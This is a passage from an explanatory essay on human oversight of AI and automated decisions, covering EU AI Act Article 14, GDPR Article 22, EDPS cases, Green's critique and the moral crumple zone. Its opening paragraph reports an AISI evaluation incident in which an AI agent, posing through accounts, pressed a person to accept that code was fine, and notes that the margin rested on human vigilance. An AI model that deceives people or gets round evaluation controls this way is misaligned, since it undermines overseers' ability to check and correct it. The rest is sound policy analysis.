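AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that he began to doubt his own conclusion when two accounts insisted the code was fine. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. AISI now plans to restrict internet access more tightly and to monitor evaluations as they run, so that it depends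 less on the vigilance of outsiders.

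## What laws and agreements require of the operator

AISI wants to rely less on people's vigilance, but many laws depend on it. They let AI systems influence important decisions about people as long as a person can step in. These laws describe what that person should be able to do, so they are good evidence of what lawmakers assume about operators, but not evidence that operators can do it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, duty by duty

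The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed requirements. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to supplement the Act's other requirements by reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements.

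A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These two kinds of measures roughly correspond to architectural and policy-based limits, but some fit both categories. For example, an on-screen reminder to check the output is built in, but it works only if the operator follows it.

The table's first column paraphrases the five abilities that Article 14 requires the provider to make possible. The other columns show how much of each ability the system's design can supply.

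| The operator must be able to | What design can supply | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Documentation, performance records, alarms | Noticing a fault that triggers no alarm |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings, or a screen that asks for the operator's view first | Doubting a plausible output |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations and access to the evidence | Comparing the output with the facts of the case |
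| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Controls for refusing and undoing | Knowing when to use them |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A working stop control and a safe state to halt in | Acting in time |

Operators who understand a system's limits do not always act on that knowledge. Most of the Volvo drivers had learned in training that the car did not detect objects on the road, but some still waited for it to avoid the bag. Monitoring for anomalies is also difficult. In the heart-sound experiment, only six of 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

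Article 14 requires the provider to enable operators to be aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, suggests that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article names no other bias and does not mention that operators also make errors when they reject good advice out of distrust. The duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where workload and management also affect it. Awareness is also a modest goal, since a person can know about a bias and still have it.

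Explanations can make it harder to interpret an output correctly. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their choices were less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation. A provider that added such explanations to comply with Article 14 could therefore make oversight worse.

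The duties to let operators override and stop a system are the easiest to meet through design, because an engineer can test whether a button works. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how much time the operator must have. In the 2018 crash of an Uber test car, the operator could brake at any moment, but the car's alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The article also sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false alarm rate. It requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" and leaves the details to technical standards and guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on the article.

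Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds little if both people make the same mistakes. Where speed and safety matter, the EDPS recommends that two reviewers work without knowing each other's decisions, so that the first judgment doesn't influence the second.

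EU or national law can exempt police, border control, migration and asylum authorities from the requirement for a second check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The exemption could therefore apply when a false match could lead to an arrest.

### Who has the duty, and when it begins

An operator who works for a company or public agency has no personal duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The provider has to make oversight possible, and the deployer has to organise it. As originally adopted, the Act required deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers also had to suspend a system they had reason to consider dangerous, and to keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

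These qualities cover much of what an operator needs for a real override. Competence and training help the operator notice and judge errors, and authority lets them refuse. Time is not included, unless it counts as "support", so a deployer could appoint a qualified person and then give them far more cases than anyone could read.

None of these rules apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Because authorities have not yet enforced the rules, it is unclear how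 strictly they will interpret "effectively overseen".

In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the oversight requirement. The first complaint is partly unfair, since Article 26 lists the qualities an overseer needs. The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove in a particular case because, for many decisions, nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. For example, a regulator can show that a facial match was false, but often can't show that a rejected applicant should have got the job.

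### What a right to human review covers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, for example by denying them a welfare benefit.

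An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require them to include human intervention.

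The word "solely" is the main limit on the right in Article 22. If a bank employee reviews the software's recommendation and considers other factors before refusing a loan, the decision falls outside the article, however much the recommendation influenced it. A token review is not enough to exclude a decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes official guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The boundary is still unclear because, as *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges, nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

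The EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A system that only proposes decisions can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even though another organisation makes the final choice.

The right to human intervention usually helps people only after the decision has been made, and only if they ask for it. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, one in ten asks for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see. Only 60 people would get the right decision. Of the 940 who would not, 900 never asked for a review.

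### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS examined what people tend to take for granted about human oversight and listed twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken. It illustrated each with at least one case:

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will work only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
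| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illness |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI gave wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that predicted reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers to England's exam regulator could not change its grading algorithm |
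| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish job centre staff had too little time, training and guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians followed wrong advice that came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments that doctors were supposed to catch |
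| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked training in a tool that assessed the risk of domestic violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | Uber's test operator was watching a television show |
| Operators want to reduce the risk | Australian welfare staff had targets for the number of debt notices |

The cases are illustrations, so they can't show how often each assumption fails. Some are also weaker evidence than others. In Durham, for example, the concern was that officers might rely on the tool too much, and the EDPS gives no figure for how often they followed it when it was wrong.

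The Polish and Australian cases are the most useful for judging Article 14 because they show how an employer can prevent staff from using an override they formally have. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above, a problem that a better display would not have solved.

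Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that in theory they had the power and understanding to override them. But management rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many processed them without a proper review. A rule requiring competent staff with the authority to override notices would not have been enough, because their targets discouraged them from using that competence or authority.

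The assumption that users will catch a system's errors has the widest consequences. A developer that relies on it may test the system less thoroughly, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that organisations may put off improvements for the same reason.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, develops that warning into a broader criticism. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches:

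| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasise that a person has discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make high-impact federal decisions |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green's sample is not exhaustive and may make an emphasis on discretion look more common than it is. Ten of the documents concern US tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare, which Green chose because they were controversial, and all ten emphasise discretion.

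Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss most of the contested government systems, because a person already makes the final decision in these systems. The restrictions may also encourage agencies to add a reviewer who merely signs off. When people do have discretion, they often use it badly. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies that demand "meaningful" input define it precisely. Together they suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds that each of these is either hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions.

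This evidence suggests that people can catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but not reliably. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In the experiments on permission prompts, people given good information caught about three quarters of unsafe requests. That protection is far from complete, but it would be useful in many offices.

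The second objection is that a promise of human oversight can lead governments to adopt systems they should reject. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates the likelihood that a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged concerns about errors and bias but allowed judges to use the score in sentencing if they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because the score is worth using only if it improves sentences, which it can't do without changing some of them.

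The objection holds even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose caseworkers at a welfare office wrongly refuse 50 claims a year without software, and a new tool would wrongly refuse 100 without human review. The table assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision.

| Arrangement | Claims wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the tool | 50 |
| Tool alone | 100 |
| Tool with reviewers who catch 60% of its errors | 40 |
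| Tool with reviewers who catch 30% of its errors | 70 |

With the weaker reviewers, oversight prevents 30 wrong refusals, but claimants are still worse off than before the office bought the tool. An official who compares the reviewed tool only with the unreviewed one would call the policy a success. Whether Green is right about a given system therefore depends on the error rate without the tool, the error rate of the tool, and the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch. It also depends on whether the agency would have rejected the tool if it could not have promised human review. Green's cases make this plausible but do not measure how often it happens.

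Green does not recommend removing people from these decisions. Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, but it would delay tools that are better than the staff they assist.

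### The moral crumple zone

A rule that puts a person in charge also makes that person an obvious target for blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the nearest human operator takes most of the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator bears the damage and the technological system's reputation is protected.

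Elish's first example is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The Kemeny commission described these wider failures but wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

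The operators did make a mistake when they shut off the emergency pumps, but Elish argues that an investigation that stops with them overlooks the people who designed the displays, set the maintenance budget and approved the training. The Uber crash is similar because the company had chosen to rely on one person's attention.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The officers should have investigated further, but the chief and the vendors had decided to give them a tool that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time.

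The AI Act's division of duties could reduce this problem, because an authority can ask whether the provider and deployer met their obligations before it looks at the operator. But it could also give companies a new defence, that a trained overseer had a stop button. The EDPS suggests a better approach, in which investigators of a missed alert ask why the system allowed an unmanageable number of alerts and why the procedures were not enough to guide a timely intervention, rather than why the operator failed to stop the problem.

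### Testing, staffing and enforcing the duties

Critics have shown that many oversight rules are vague, but these rules can become more precise. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives an example from security screening. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught them. This gives the screener practice and lets the employer measure the catch rate.

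A welfare agency could similarly test its reviewers with invented claims that carry a wrong recommendation. If they caught 60 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 50% to 69%, far narrower than any estimate based on the few real errors that come to light. The agency would know the right answer to each claim, so it would also avoid much of the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe in proving automation bias. It would need to include some correct recommendations too, or reviewers could score well by rejecting everything.

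Planted cases are also a better test than counting overrides. Some official guidance treats it as a sign that a decision is really automated if reviewers nearly always agree with the algorithm. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been careless, or the system may usually have been right. Requiring more disagreement would encourage officers to override good recommendations too.

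An inspector can check staffing more easily than whether reviewers are paying attention. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can complete 42 in seven hours. An inspector who finds that an office assigns each reviewer 200 cases a day knows that most of those cases do not get a proper review. The inspector can also check the logs for the time spent on each case and ask whether managers have punished overrides or set targets like those in Robodebt, all without having to prove that a particular decision was biased.

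Training can reduce automation bias if trainees experience the system's failures, according to research cited by the EDPS. Green writes that training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, which is a reason to measure overseers' performance after training instead of accepting a certificate as proof of competence.

Another argument for human review does not depend on how often reviewers catch errors. A person who has lost a benefit can explain circumstances that the software never recorded, such as an employer's mistake in the income data. This gives the reviewer evidence independent of the system, which a colleague rereading the same file would not have. The person also has someone who must listen and respond. Green accepts that justice in individual cases can require human judgment, and cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human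 ones.

Article 22 combines the right to human intervention with the right to express a view and contest the decision. The intervention must come from the *controller*, the organisation responsible for the data, so the organisation cannot leave the matter to its software supplier. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result, because a complaints officer who can only repeat the algorithm's decision cannot give the claimant a remedy.
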